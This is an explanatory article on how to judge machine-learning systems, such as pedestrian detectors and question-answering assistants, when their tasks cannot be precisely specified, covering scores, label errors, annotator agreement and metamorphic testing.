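# Judging when a machine-learning system is good enough for a task that cannot be specified precisely

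## Tasks that can be described but not specified

In machine learning, a computer derives a program's behaviour from examples, instead of a programmer writing the rules. Engineers use it for tasks such as finding the people in a camera image, translating a sentence, or answering a question asked in ordinary language. These tasks take only a few words to describe, but nobody has managed to write rules that determine, for every image or every question, which outputs are correct. This makes the resulting systems hard to judge, because the usual way to check software is to compare what it does with a statement of what it should do. Statisticians, software engineers and safety engineers have therefore had to find other ways to judge how good such a system is and when it is good enough to use.

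Ordinary software can have an exact specification. For a function that takes a calendar date and returns the next one, the Gregorian calendar fixes the answer for every valid date. The date after 28 February 2028 is 29 February, but the date after 28 February 2100 is 1 March, because century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. A programmer who forgets this rule writes a function that is wrong for only one date in the next hundred years. The function is right more than 99.99 percent of the time, but it still has a bug, even if its owner decides that fixing it isn't worth the money.

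A pedestrian detector is the component of a car that receives camera images and reports where there are people on foot. Its developers know before testing that it will miss somebody and that it will sometimes report a person where there is a litter bin. They test it to find out how often these errors happen and in what circumstances. One missed pedestrian in a large test adds to the error count but does not by itself make the detector unacceptable. A general question-answering assistant differs even more from the date function, because many of the things people ask it have no list of right answers to check its outputs against.

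### Terms and scores

A specification, in the strict sense, states which outputs are correct for every permitted input. The date function's specification is a few lines long. Verification means checking a program against its specification. Validation means checking whether the program, or the specification itself, serves its intended users. If a bank asked for "the next date" but needed the next working day, a flawless date function would pass verification but fail validation.

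In machine learning, a model is the program that comes out of training: a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets so that the outputs match a collection of examples, the training data. Developers keep back other examples, the test set, and score the finished model on those, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training data and still fail on anything new. (Practitioners also speak of a "validation set", on which they compare candidate models during development. That is a different use of the word.)

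The most common scores come from a table of counts. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 small image crops, of which people have marked 200 as containing a pedestrian, and a detector produces these (invented) results:

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian present |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a pedestrian | 170 | 80 |
| Detector reports none | 30 | 9,720 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, 9,890 of 10,000, or 98.9 percent. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, 170 of 200, or 85 percent. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, 170 of 250, or 68 percent. Accuracy makes the detector look better than it is because pedestrians are rare in the test set. A program that always answered "none" would have 98 percent accuracy and zero recall.

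There is also a trade-off between recall and precision. Most detectors give each crop a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which the detector reports a pedestrian. Lowering the threshold finds more of the 200 pedestrians but also reports more litter bins. The right threshold depends on how serious it is for a car to fail to brake for a person, compared with braking for nothing in fast traffic. All three figures also assume that the reference labels, which people assigned to the crops, are correct. The reliability of those labels is a separate problem.

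### From a missing specification to fit

The case for judging these systems differently from ordinary software runs like this:

1. A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification.
2. The tasks that people hand to machine learning have no specification.
3. So nobody can establish that the resulting model is correct.
4. What people can still assess is its fit, that is, how well it serves a given use despite some wrong outputs.
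5. Whether something serves a use is a question of validation, so the assessment of a model is validation and not verification.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* takes from the philosopher Raymond Turner the idea that a specification is whatever has "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. Without a specification, then, there is no standard for calling a system correct. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) contrasts tasks that lack one with Alan Turing's factorial program, which Turing proved computes the mathematical factorial. No comparable mathematical definition exists for recognising cats or translating English into Hindi, and the textbook gives this as the whole point of using deep learning for them.

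Step 3 is easy to overstate, because a task can have right answers even without a specification. Most people who look at a crop can say whether it contains a pedestrian without a rule that covers all possible crops. But without a specification, nobody can deduce the right answers for unjudged crops from the ones people have judged. A proof could cover every date for the date function, whereas the detector's performance on other crops has to be inferred from the test cases.

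The lack of a specification does not by itself justify judging a model by fit, which means tolerating some mistakes. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) points out that even with a strict yes-or-no standard for each prediction, nobody would expect a model to meet it on every input. Developers would be happy with 30 percent right answers on some hard problems, while on others 99 percent is acceptable but not great. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of requiring a car to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre in the distance ahead. Apart from the word "pedestrian", that requirement is precise, yet current perception systems cannot meet it with probability 1. Tolerance for mistakes therefore rests on a judgement about what is achievable and the consequences of the mistakes.

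Kästner and colleagues sum up the attitude with an aphorism usually credited to the statistician George Box: "All models are wrong, but some are useful." Box had in mind scientific models such as Newton's laws, which are wrong at very high speeds but work well for predicting the path of a thrown ball. The analogy is a little loose, because a detector's report about a particular crop can be true. But Box's question of whether a model is good enough for its application still applies.

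ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that developers have completely specified the safety requirements of each component. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) estimated what share of the standard's recommended methods would still apply without a specification, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. The share was 50 percent for verification methods and 52 percent for testing methods. Those figures assume that engineers can read the program and follow its logic, which they mostly can't do with a neural network, the kind of model behind most current detectors. For a program that has a specification but is hard to read, the figures were 26 percent for verification and 97 percent for testing. Salay and Czarnecki scored the two problems separately, although a neural pedestrian detector has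 both.

### Why nobody can write it down

"There is no specification" covers several different situations, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the concept has unclear borders. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, starts from Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot". This excludes wheelchair users, whom the developers of a detector certainly mean to include. Writing "person" instead includes them, but then "person" needs a definition, the dictionary offers "human", and each new definition uses another word that needs explaining. Other unclear cases include a life-size figure on a bus-shelter poster, a shop-window dummy on a delivery trolley, somebody in a bear costume, and a child on a parent's shoulders, who could be counted with the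 parent as one pedestrian or two. The unclear border also matters in practice. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, cites a skateboard that detection algorithms ignored because it moved faster than the walkers in the training data.

Many of these questions can be settled simply by making a decision. The detector is there to keep the car from hitting people, so the wheelchair user, the skateboarder and the bear all count and the poster does not, regardless of the dictionary definition. Delseny and colleagues add in a footnote that the wheelchair example may be called an invalid specification, not just an ambiguous one. A committee could rule on several hundred such cases. New ones would keep turning up, though probably less and less often, and cases like the bear are rare on most streets.

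Even if the committee finished, it would still have no rule that a computer could apply to an image, because people can apply the concept without being able to state how. An image reaches the detector as a grid of numbers, and someone who recognises a pedestrian at a glance cannot say which properties of the grid make it an image of a pedestrian. Delseny and colleagues call this a semantic gap between the concept and the data. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules capture human categories only in part and that people also need examples.

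The instruction "Report every human being within 50 metres" determines the right answer for nearly every scene, provided somebody can walk over and look. But it doesn't define a human being in terms of pixels, so a tester can apply it to images only by asking a person to judge each one. Sometimes even a person can't tell from the image. A figure twelve pixels high at dusk may be a man or a post, and someone would have to check on the road to find out.

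With a general assistant, the trouble is more often that users want different things. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) separate the description of what a task should accomplish from that of how to check a solution. "Solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, since anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the equation. "What is the longest river in the world?" is a clear request, they argue, but a user who has to ask cannot tell that "Mississippi" is wrong. (Geographers still disagree about whether the Nile or the Amazon is longer.) "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" leaves open whether the user means Venice in Italy or near Los Angeles, Paris in France or in Texas, and travel by car or by plane. The assistant can resolve this by asking, or by stating its assumptions in the answer. Neither approach can fix a request for a poem about a white horse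 in Shakespeare's style, because the user may not know what a good one looks like before seeing it. Two readers can also disagree about the same poem without either being mistaken.

Developers of assistants publish long documents on how their models should behave, and some call them specifications. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) checked five OpenAI models against the company's document. Frequent violations by all five models were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models' replies diverged strongly. Inspection showed that some of the document's principles conflict directly. In other scenarios, very different replies all passed as compliant. Three leading language models used as graders agreed only moderately on which replies complied. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that people who rank outputs for training have to use their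 own discretion where principles conflict or don't cover the case.

These scenarios are contested, so they do not show how often the document fails to settle everyday questions. It probably fails much less often on those. The scenarios do show that the document is a specification only in the loose sense, because it rules out some answers but leaves a choice among the rest.

### Ordinary software has loose specifications too

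Software engineers can object that the date function is a textbook case and that hardly any real program has a specification like it. Kästner and colleagues agree that most specifications they meet in practice are informal text, that many cover only part of the behaviour, and that some programs have no written specification. Stoica and colleagues add that developers write formal specifications mainly where failure would be disastrous, as in chip design or reactor control, while text editors and even databases are only tested on common inputs. Delseny and colleagues note that any definition outside mathematics is ambiguous in the way "pedestrian" is.

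Kästner and colleagues reply that for ordinary software somebody could, in principle, supply a specification on demand. Their example is a program that computes taxes. Its result for a given household is right or wrong, and nobody calls the program "95 percent accurate". When a figure is wrong, an engineer can trace the error to the part of the program that failed.

How many described tasks could in principle be specified is partly an empirical question. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses programming tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark that pairs bug reports from open-source projects with tests that a repair must pass. It tries to turn each report into a formal specification precise enough to settle a dispute over one of the tests. In six runs over 349 tasks, it correctly detected the conflict in 1,301 of 2,094 attempts, or 62 percent. In some tasks, the report did not settle the disputed point. In *Are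 LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), language models wrote formal specifications for programs known to be faulty. A faithful specification should expose the fault. GPT-5.5 produced the most specifications that the faulty programs failed to satisfy, but only about a third of those specifications were correct.

Both results concern how well automated tools write specifications, not whether a task can be specified at all. Of 99 wrong verdicts that *SpecGuard* audited, 69 percent came from the step that connects the specification to the test, and only 20 percent from a specification that was incorrect or too narrow. The successes matter more for the argument because they show that those tasks could be specified. One report, about a domain-name encoding called Punycode, became about 190 lines in the formal language Lean, including the general encoding algorithm.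 Nobody knows how to write such a specification for "pedestrian".

The objection is right that the contrast is one of degree in daily practice, and that many working programs are closer to the detector than to the date function. But there is still a difference in how people can resolve a dispute. Two engineers who disagree about a Punycode string can settle the matter by working through the algorithm.

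The objection is also a reason not to conclude that nothing about a detector can be specified. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) accepts the phrase "inherently unspecifiable" only for complete specifications. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives a modest example of a partial specification, a rule that pedestrians must be less than nine feet tall, which by itself lets a program reject some false reports.

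In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) see little prospect of formally specifying the module that tells humans from other objects. They propose specifying the whole car instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. This requirement is precise, and it avoids the question of what counts as a pedestrian. But part of the difficulty shifts to detection, since a car can only keep its distance from objects that its sensors and software have picked up. For a general assistant, it is hard to say what the equivalent of the minimum distance would be.

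### The data or the model as the specification

Another response is that the specification does exist, in the data. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. In their example, the parties first agree on a mix of 40 percent fine days, 30 percent fine nights, 20 percent rainy days and 10 percent rainy nights. Then they set the results the model must reach in each condition. On a fine day it must correctly classify 90 percent of pedestrians and 80 percent of vehicles, and on a fine night 85 percent of both. Delseny and colleagues similarly argue that in some cases data may be the only way to express the intended function, so the dataset has to count as part of the specification and meet the same standards of correctness, completeness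 and consistency.

This is sound advice, because it makes somebody responsible for the contents of the dataset and gives a buyer and a supplier something they can both sign. But it doesn't follow that a dataset can serve as a specification. Salay and Czarnecki argue that training data cannot, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set is finite and may not even be representative. Comparing the model with its training data also proves little, because training has already made the model fit those data as closely as it could. That last objection doesn't apply to test data, but Kuwajima and colleagues concede that test data usually come from the same source as the training data, and that their relation to what the car will meet on the road is unknown.

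An agreed requirement to classify 90 percent of pedestrians correctly still depends on a definition of "pedestrian", and it doesn't specify which 10 percent the model may get wrong. A detector could meet the requirement while missing every wheelchair user.

Descriptions and specifications can contain the same information, but Turner distinguishes them by what people correct when a statement and the system disagree. The statement is a specification if they correct the system, and a description if they correct the statement. When a detector's output contradicts a label, engineers look at the image. Often they blame the detector, but sometimes they find that the annotator overlooked a man behind a van, and they change the label. Turner allows that people also revise ordinary specifications that misstate what the client wanted, so relabelling alone does not disqualify the dataset as a specification.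 The more serious limit is that the dataset does not define the correct output for images outside it, which include almost everything the car will encounter.

By Turner's test, a trained detector is not its own specification, because when it misses a child, people retrain it rather than conclude that there was no child. Some have called the model the specification, derived from data by the training procedure, because it yields an output for every image, but that would mean the detector could never be wrong. The model does serve as a specification when engineers copy it onto the chip in a car, which often requires compressing it or translating it into another format. They compare the copy's outputs with the original's and treat any mismatch as an error in the copy. This is verification in the full sense, but the copy can pass it and still miss exactly the same pedestrians as the original.

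## Deciding whether a single output is right

Engineers can check a compressed detector against the original, but they need some other way to tell whether the original's outputs are right. Software testers call any procedure that does this a test oracle. For example, a printed calendar can serve as an oracle for the date function.

Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour in a test, though it may give no verdict in some cases. They compare real oracles with an imaginary one, the "ground truth", which is always right but which they say nobody can know except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. Checking that the date function doesn't crash is complete but not sound, because the check would pass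 even if the function returned 1 April for the day after 28 February.

Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if finding the right output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. People often write a program because they don't know the answer, as with a large physical simulation. One of Weyuker's remedies was to have someone independently write a second program and compare the two. Patel and Hierons still used the term "non-testable" in their 2017 survey of testing techniques. However, of the 694 publications on oracles that Barr and colleagues counted from 1978 to 2012, only 56 are about coping without an automatic oracle, while 317 are about oracles that come from a formal specification.

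A pedestrian detector only partly fits Weyuker's definition. A person can judge most crops within seconds, so an oracle exists, but having people check every output of every new version is impractical. A second, independent program helps less here, because without a specification its developers would train another model, probably on similar data, and the two could share mistakes. Developers therefore have annotators mark the people in a set of images once, and a program compares each version's outputs with these reference labels. The comparison is easy to repeat, but the labels can be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats all oracles as fallible aids that can pass a faulty program or fail a good one, and a wrong label can cause either error.

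Even the comparison needs a rule, because a detector reports a rectangle, called a bounding box, that never matches the annotator's box exactly. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, accept a report if the area the two boxes share is more than half of the total area they cover. They make every box 0.41 times as wide as it is tall, so a person 100 pixels tall gets a box 41 pixels wide. If the detector's box is the same size but 13 pixels too far to the side, the ratio of shared to total area is 28/54, or 0.52, and the report counts as correct. At 14 pixels the ratio is 27/55, or 0.49, and the report counts as two errors, a missed pedestrian and a false report. The scores of the sixteen detectors they tested hardly changed for thresholds below about 0.6, so the exact choice of threshold in that range matters little.

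### The rules behind the labels

Annotators marking thousands of people need instructions for doubtful cases, and whoever writes the scoring program has to decide which labels to count. Together, these rules define much of what counts as a correct detection, but few people who quote a detector's score have read them.

Dollár and colleagues built the Caltech dataset from about ten hours of video filmed from a car in Los Angeles. Annotators spent about 400 hours producing 350,000 boxes around some 2,300 pedestrians. They used the label "Person" for individuals, "People" for groups too dense to separate, and "Person?" where they weren't sure. The scoring program ignores every "People" and "Person?" box, every box less than 20 pixels high, and every box that the edge of the image cuts off. Whether a detector reports or misses the people in these boxes doesn't affect its score.

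For *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) labelled about 35,000 people in 5,000 street images from 27 cities, mostly German. They sorted the people into pedestrians (walking, running or standing), riders of bicycles and motorbikes, sitting people, and people in unusual postures. The usual score covers only the "reasonable" subset, which consists of pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with no more than 35 percent of the body hidden. It leaves out the other three groups, about 17 percent of the people labelled, however large or visible they are. Annotators also marked posters, statues, shop-window dummies and reflections as regions to ignore, so a detector that mistook every poster for a person would not lower its score, even though a car using it might brake for each one.

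Other datasets define pedestrians differently. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset (2018)* includes people who are sitting, lying or behind glass, and it classes a wheelchair user as a rider, with a separate box for the wheelchair. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes? (2025)*, the night-time image dataset LLVIP counts riders, passengers and people squatting on the pavement as pedestrians. So two detectors with the same recall, each measured on a different dataset, may differ in whether they find cyclists.

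Some of these exclusions are reasonable. Dollár and colleagues report that annotators can't reliably identify people less than 30 pixels tall, so a detector would be scored against guesses. But a limit in pixels is a poor substitute for a limit in metres. By their formula, an adult 50 pixels tall in the Caltech images is about 36 metres away, a distance a car travelling at 55 km/h covers in 2.4 seconds. In the sharper CityPersons images, an adult of the same pixel height is roughly 80 metres away.

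The limit on hidden body parts causes a worse problem, because it can exclude somebody standing directly in front of the car. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, a 2022 workshop paper by Feifel, Franke and colleagues, describes this problem. They calculated that a car travelling at 30 km/h needs 22 metres to brake, and gave a separate score for clearly visible pedestrians within that distance. The CityPersons validation images contained 348 of these, against 1,269 clearly visible people further away. They trained four detector designs eleven times each. The design that came last on the "reasonable" subset came second on the nearby pedestrians. However, the same design came first on both, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped, so the new ranking is only weak evidence about which detector to buy. The results do show that the usual score depends heavily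 on distant people.

### A human baseline and two sets of labels

In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016), two expert annotators marked the pedestrians by hand in the 4,024 test frames of the Caltech dataset. They saw the frames in random order, without the rest of the video, because most detectors also work on single images. On the roughly 10 percent of frames that were labelled twice, the results differed by a single box. At about 95 percent recall, the best detectors of 2015 made ten times as many errors as the annotators.

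The people did badly only when Zhang and colleagues raised the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.8. The cause was errors in the original labels. Caltech's annotators had marked each pedestrian in only some frames, and software had filled in the frames between. The software did not allow for people bobbing up and down as they walk, so many boxes were slightly too high or too low. Some other labels were missing, and others marked something that was not a person.

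Zhang and colleagues therefore relabelled the data, this time letting annotators watch the whole video. The detector Checkerboards, the best at the time, had a miss rate of 18.5 percent on the old labels and 15.8 percent on the new ones. (This is an average of the share of pedestrians missed, over settings that allow between one false report per hundred images and one per image.) Neither the detector nor the images had changed. They also trained an older detector, ACF, on each set of labels and scored both versions against each set, using images held back from training:

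| Labels used in training | Miss rate on the original labels | Miss rate on the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| New | 41.3% | 34.3% |

Each version looks better on the kind of labels it was trained on, so the table alone doesn't show which labels are right. A detector trained on a separate dataset, INRIA, provided better evidence. Its boxes overlapped more with the new labels (median overlap 0.84) than with the old ones (0.76).

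The tenfold gap no longer exists. *PedHunter (2019)* reported a miss rate of 2.3 percent on Caltech, but its developers had by then re-annotated the dataset by hand again. That figure can be fairly compared with the 18.5 percent of 2015 only if both were measured on the same test labels.

### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so they first used a trained model to flag labels likely to be wrong. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged item (or, for two very large datasets, each item in a sample of those flagged). If fewer than three confirmed the existing label, it counted as an error.

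About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent across the datasets, ranging from 0.15 percent for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10 percent for QuickDraw (doodles). In ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or 5.8 percent.

These are lower bounds, because nobody had looked at the items that the model did not flag. When experts checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs, they faulted 16 percent of them, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20 percent. But only one in five of the faulted photographs had a single better label. More than half showed both the thing on the label and something else that ImageNet has a category for, so the original label was one of several right answers.

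### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose each item has one of two labels, a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the model's own mistakes. A model whose true accuracy is *a* then agrees with the label in two situations. Either both are right, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *e*) of cases, or both are wrong, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*e*, since with only two labels two wrong answers must be the same. So:

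measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With *e* = 3 percent, a model that is right 95 percent of the time scores 92.3 percent, and a perfect model scores 97 percent. Under these assumptions, the better model still gets the higher score, and the gap between two models' scores is only 6 percent smaller than the gap between their true accuracies. Anyone who knows *e* can calculate the true accuracy from the score.

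A model that makes the same mistakes as the labellers gets credit for them. If 3 percent of the labels are wrong, a model that reproduces every label scores 100 percent, while a model that is always right scores 97 percent.

Label errors distort the scores more when the cases of interest are rare. In the test set of 10,000 crops with 200 pedestrians, annotators who mislabelled 3 percent of all crops regardless of content would label 194 of the real pedestrians and 294 empty crops as pedestrians. A perfect detector would find only 194 of these 488, for a measured recall of 40 percent. Real annotators seldom see people in empty crops. If their only error is to overlook 3 percent of the pedestrians, the perfect detector has a measured recall of 100 percent but a precision of 97 percent, because six of its correct reports count as false. Correcting recall or precision therefore requires knowing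 how the label errors divide between missed pedestrians and mislabelled empty crops, as well as the overall error rate.

Northcutt and colleagues found signs that models copy labeling mistakes. They compared 34 models on the ImageNet photographs for which the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large model, ranked first by the original, wrong labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some of this reversal is automatic, because a model that reproduces a wrong label can't also match the corrected one. Large models probably reproduced the wrong labels so often because the training data contain the same systematic mistakes. The selection of photographs may also have contributed to the reversal, since the model that flagged them was a ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18.

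Correcting the labels left the ranking of the 34 models on the full test set largely unchanged. The dataset was fairly clean, with a clear correction for about 3 percent of labels. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if that share rose to about 9 percent. Developers with noisier data would benefit from correcting their test labels before choosing between models.

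### When labellers disagree

An annotator who carelessly overlooked a man behind a van will correct the label once somebody points him out. A second look at the same image doesn't help with a twelve-pixel figure at dusk, because the image doesn't contain enough information. The full video may, and if it doesn't, the figure should be labeled "ignore". Two annotators who count a child on a parent's shoulders differently can both see the child, so they need a rule for how to count. Even careful, well-informed readers may continue to disagree about a poem.

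Data about opinions contain more items for which no answer wins a majority. Northcutt and colleagues examined film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and the workers checking the labels rejected 725 of them. In 552 of these cases, no answer had a majority. Some of the workers may have read carelessly, but a review can also be lukewarm.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label, but it is misleading for rare things. Suppose two annotators each mark 200 of the 10,000 crops as pedestrians, and 150 of these are the same crops. They agree on 99 percent of all crops, yet a quarter of the pedestrians that one reports are missing from the other's list. If each had marked 2 percent of crops at random, they would have agreed on 96.08 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest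 possible improvement. Here it is (99 − 96.08) / (100 − 96.08), or about 0.74. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Even with a kappa of 1, the labels can be wrong, since two annotators can follow the same bad rule.

Most datasets have a single label per item, often chosen by majority vote. If each labeller independently mislabels 10 percent of items, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8 percent and a majority of five on 0.9 percent. A single label also keeps scoring simple and suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a car should brake. But voting only reduces independent errors. If nearly everyone mistakes a figure at dusk for a post, more votes just make the wrong label look more certain. Voting can also overrule the one labeller who noticed a man behind a van, so for a detector it makes sense to recheck any image in which even one labeller in five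 saw a person.

Another objection to majority voting, raised by researchers in language processing, is that a 3–2 split and a 5–0 split produce the same label. These researchers call the spread of judgements human label variation. If six geographers out of ten say the world's longest river is the Nile and four say the Amazon, a majority vote marks an assistant that answers "the Amazon" as wrong, though four of the ten experts agree with it. A test can instead keep all ten answers and score each assistant by the share of experts who gave the same one, so that "the Nile" scores 0.6 and "the Amazon" 0.4. No single answer can score more than 0.6 on this question, so an assistant's score should be compared with 0.6 rather than 1. A tester can also ask the assistant for probabilities and compare them with the 60–40 split, which gives credit for probabilities that reflect the experts' disagreement.

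The question about travelling from Venice to Paris would also produce a spread of answers, but only because people read it differently. They would accept each other's answers once they knew which Venice each had in mind. A majority vote would count only the most common reading as right, whereas the tester can see from the spread that the question is ambiguous.

Keeping the spread of answers also has drawbacks. Five judgements give only a very rough estimate of it. If three people out of five choose an answer, the share in the wider population could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The spread also includes careless mistakes and depends on who was asked. Northcutt and colleagues avoided the choice by leaving items without an agreed label out of their corrected scores, so those scores cover only items on which people agree. For most projects it is sensible to store every labeller's answer,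 with a note of the reason where two of them differ. A tester can still compute the majority from these answers, which would be lost if only the majority were stored.

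## Requirements that can be written down and tested

Reference labels cost money and some are wrong, but a tester can sometimes find a mistake without them. If a detector finds a person in a photograph but not in its mirror image, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The rule that mirroring must not remove a person is a partial specification, which constrains the detector's outputs without fully determining them.

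Salay and Czarnecki want developers to write the strongest partial specification they can find for each safety requirement. The simplest is a condition on single outputs, such as the limit on a pedestrian's height. That limit can only rule reports out, but other conditions can confirm them. A standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, all properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian, though many pedestrians don't fit that description. The height limit is easier to apply, because a program can estimate height from the size of the box and the distance. To apply the description, the program would have to recognise arms and legs, which nobody has specified either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

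### Splitting off what engineers can specify

Salay and Czarnecki also propose checking, before development starts, whether engineers can specify each safety requirement completely. If they can, they should program it in the ordinary way and use machine learning only for the rest. For example, "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs machine learning, but engineers can program "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" using radar and laser sensors. Where one component has to do both, they should build obstacle detection separately.

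Sometimes the programmed part makes the learned part unnecessary. A car that stops for every obstacle will stop for pedestrians without having to recognise them. Seshia and colleagues make a similar proposal, that the car keep a minimum distance from all objects. Salay and Czarnecki point out that this fails when the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which is the person. The car also needs to recognise people in everyday driving, because a person at the kerb may step into the road and a litter bin won't. If it can't tell them apart, it must either pass people too fast or crawl past bins.

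An assistant can do arithmetic with a calculator program, which has a specification. But the assistant still has to turn the user's words into the right calculation, and there is no specification for doing that.

Engineers can also specify the conditions of use, which for a driving system are called the operational design domain. The domain might be city streets by day with visibility of at least 200 metres. The detector then has to meet its requirements only in those conditions, but the car has to detect when it is leaving them, for instance because fog is thickening. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), which is based on seven group interviews with a total of 19 practitioners from five companies, lists this detection among the challenges. The domain also helps developers collect data, because they can sort their images by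 its categories and look for more where they have too few. If the domain includes snowy nights, for example, they can check whether they have enough images of them.

Such limits are harder to enforce for an assistant. A company can declare that its assistant answers only billing questions, but customers can type anything, and recognising a billing question is another task that can't be specified precisely.

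### Invariants and metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule that links a system's outputs for related inputs. Many such rules have the form

h(f(x)) = f(g(x))

where *f* is the system, *x* an input, *g* a change to the input, and *h* the change that should follow in the output. If the output should stay the same, *h* does nothing and the rule becomes f(g(x)) = f(x). The change *g* is then an invariant of the system.

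In the mirror test, *g* mirrors the image and *h* mirrors the boxes. If the image is 1,000 pixels wide and the detector's box runs from 300 to 341 pixels from the left edge, the box in the mirrored image should run from 659 to 700. The label "pedestrian" and the size of the box should not change. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues) therefore recommends stating for each output whether it should stay the same or change.

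"Light fog should not remove a clearly visible person" takes more work to turn into a test. The tester first needs a *g* that simulates fog. A common formula mixes each pixel's original brightness with the grey of the fog and weights the original by e^(−βd), where *d* is the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. If visibility is 500 metres, β is about 0.006 per metre, and the weight for an object 30 metres away is 84 percent. Suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 40 (on a scale from 0 to 255), the wall just behind it 120, and the fog 200. The coat then becomes 66 and the wall 133, so the difference between them shrinks from 80 to 67, and people would still see the coat easily.

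The tester then runs the detector on both images and checks that each person reported in the clear image, up to a chosen distance, is also reported in the foggy one. Requiring identical boxes would be too strict, so the tester can accept any two that overlap by more than half. The test needs no labels, but somebody should look at the pairs that fail, because the detector may have mistaken a litter bin for a person in the clear image and correctly left it out in the foggy one.

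Hu and colleagues found this problem in YOLO v4, a widely used object detector. They added so little noise to a street photograph that a formula modelling human vision rated it invisible. YOLO then labelled a sign as a traffic light, but also detected a car it had missed before. Both changes violate the invariant, but only the first is a new mistake. A single photograph is enough to prove that the detector violates the invariant, but not to estimate how often.

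For an assistant, the corresponding requirement is that rewording a question should not change the facts in the answer. If the assistant answers "the Nile" to "What is the longest river in the world?" and "the Amazon" to "Which of the world's rivers is the longest?", it has contradicted itself, and the tester can record a failure without settling which river is longer. Here *h* preserves the facts but can change the wording, so a person or an automated judge (a language model that grades outputs) has to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. The tester also has to check that the new question means the same as the original. For example, "How long is the flight from Venice to Paris?" is narrower than "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?"

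Assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers can disagree even if rewording the question has no effect. If an assistant answers "the Nile" 80 percent of the time and "the Amazon" 20 percent, however the question is worded, then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of pairs of answers will disagree. The tester should therefore also repeat the original question word for word. If those answers disagree as often as answers to the reworded question do, the rewording isn't causing the inconsistency.

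### Behavioural tests of language software

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned such relations into a general method called CheckList. The tester draws up a table. Its rows are abilities that the task needs, such as handling negation, names or spelling mistakes, and its columns are three kinds of test:

- A minimum functionality test consists of simple cases with known answers.
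- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the output alone.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

A program can generate many test cases from a template. For example, "I didn't love the food" becomes a template with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun, and the program fills the slots from word lists.

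Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on three commercial services that rate text as positive, neutral or negative. These are some of the failure rates from November 2019:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a place name should not change the rating | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Adding a random web address or user name should not change the rating | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
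| Adding an insult such as "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| "The food is not poor" should not count as negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not count as negative | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

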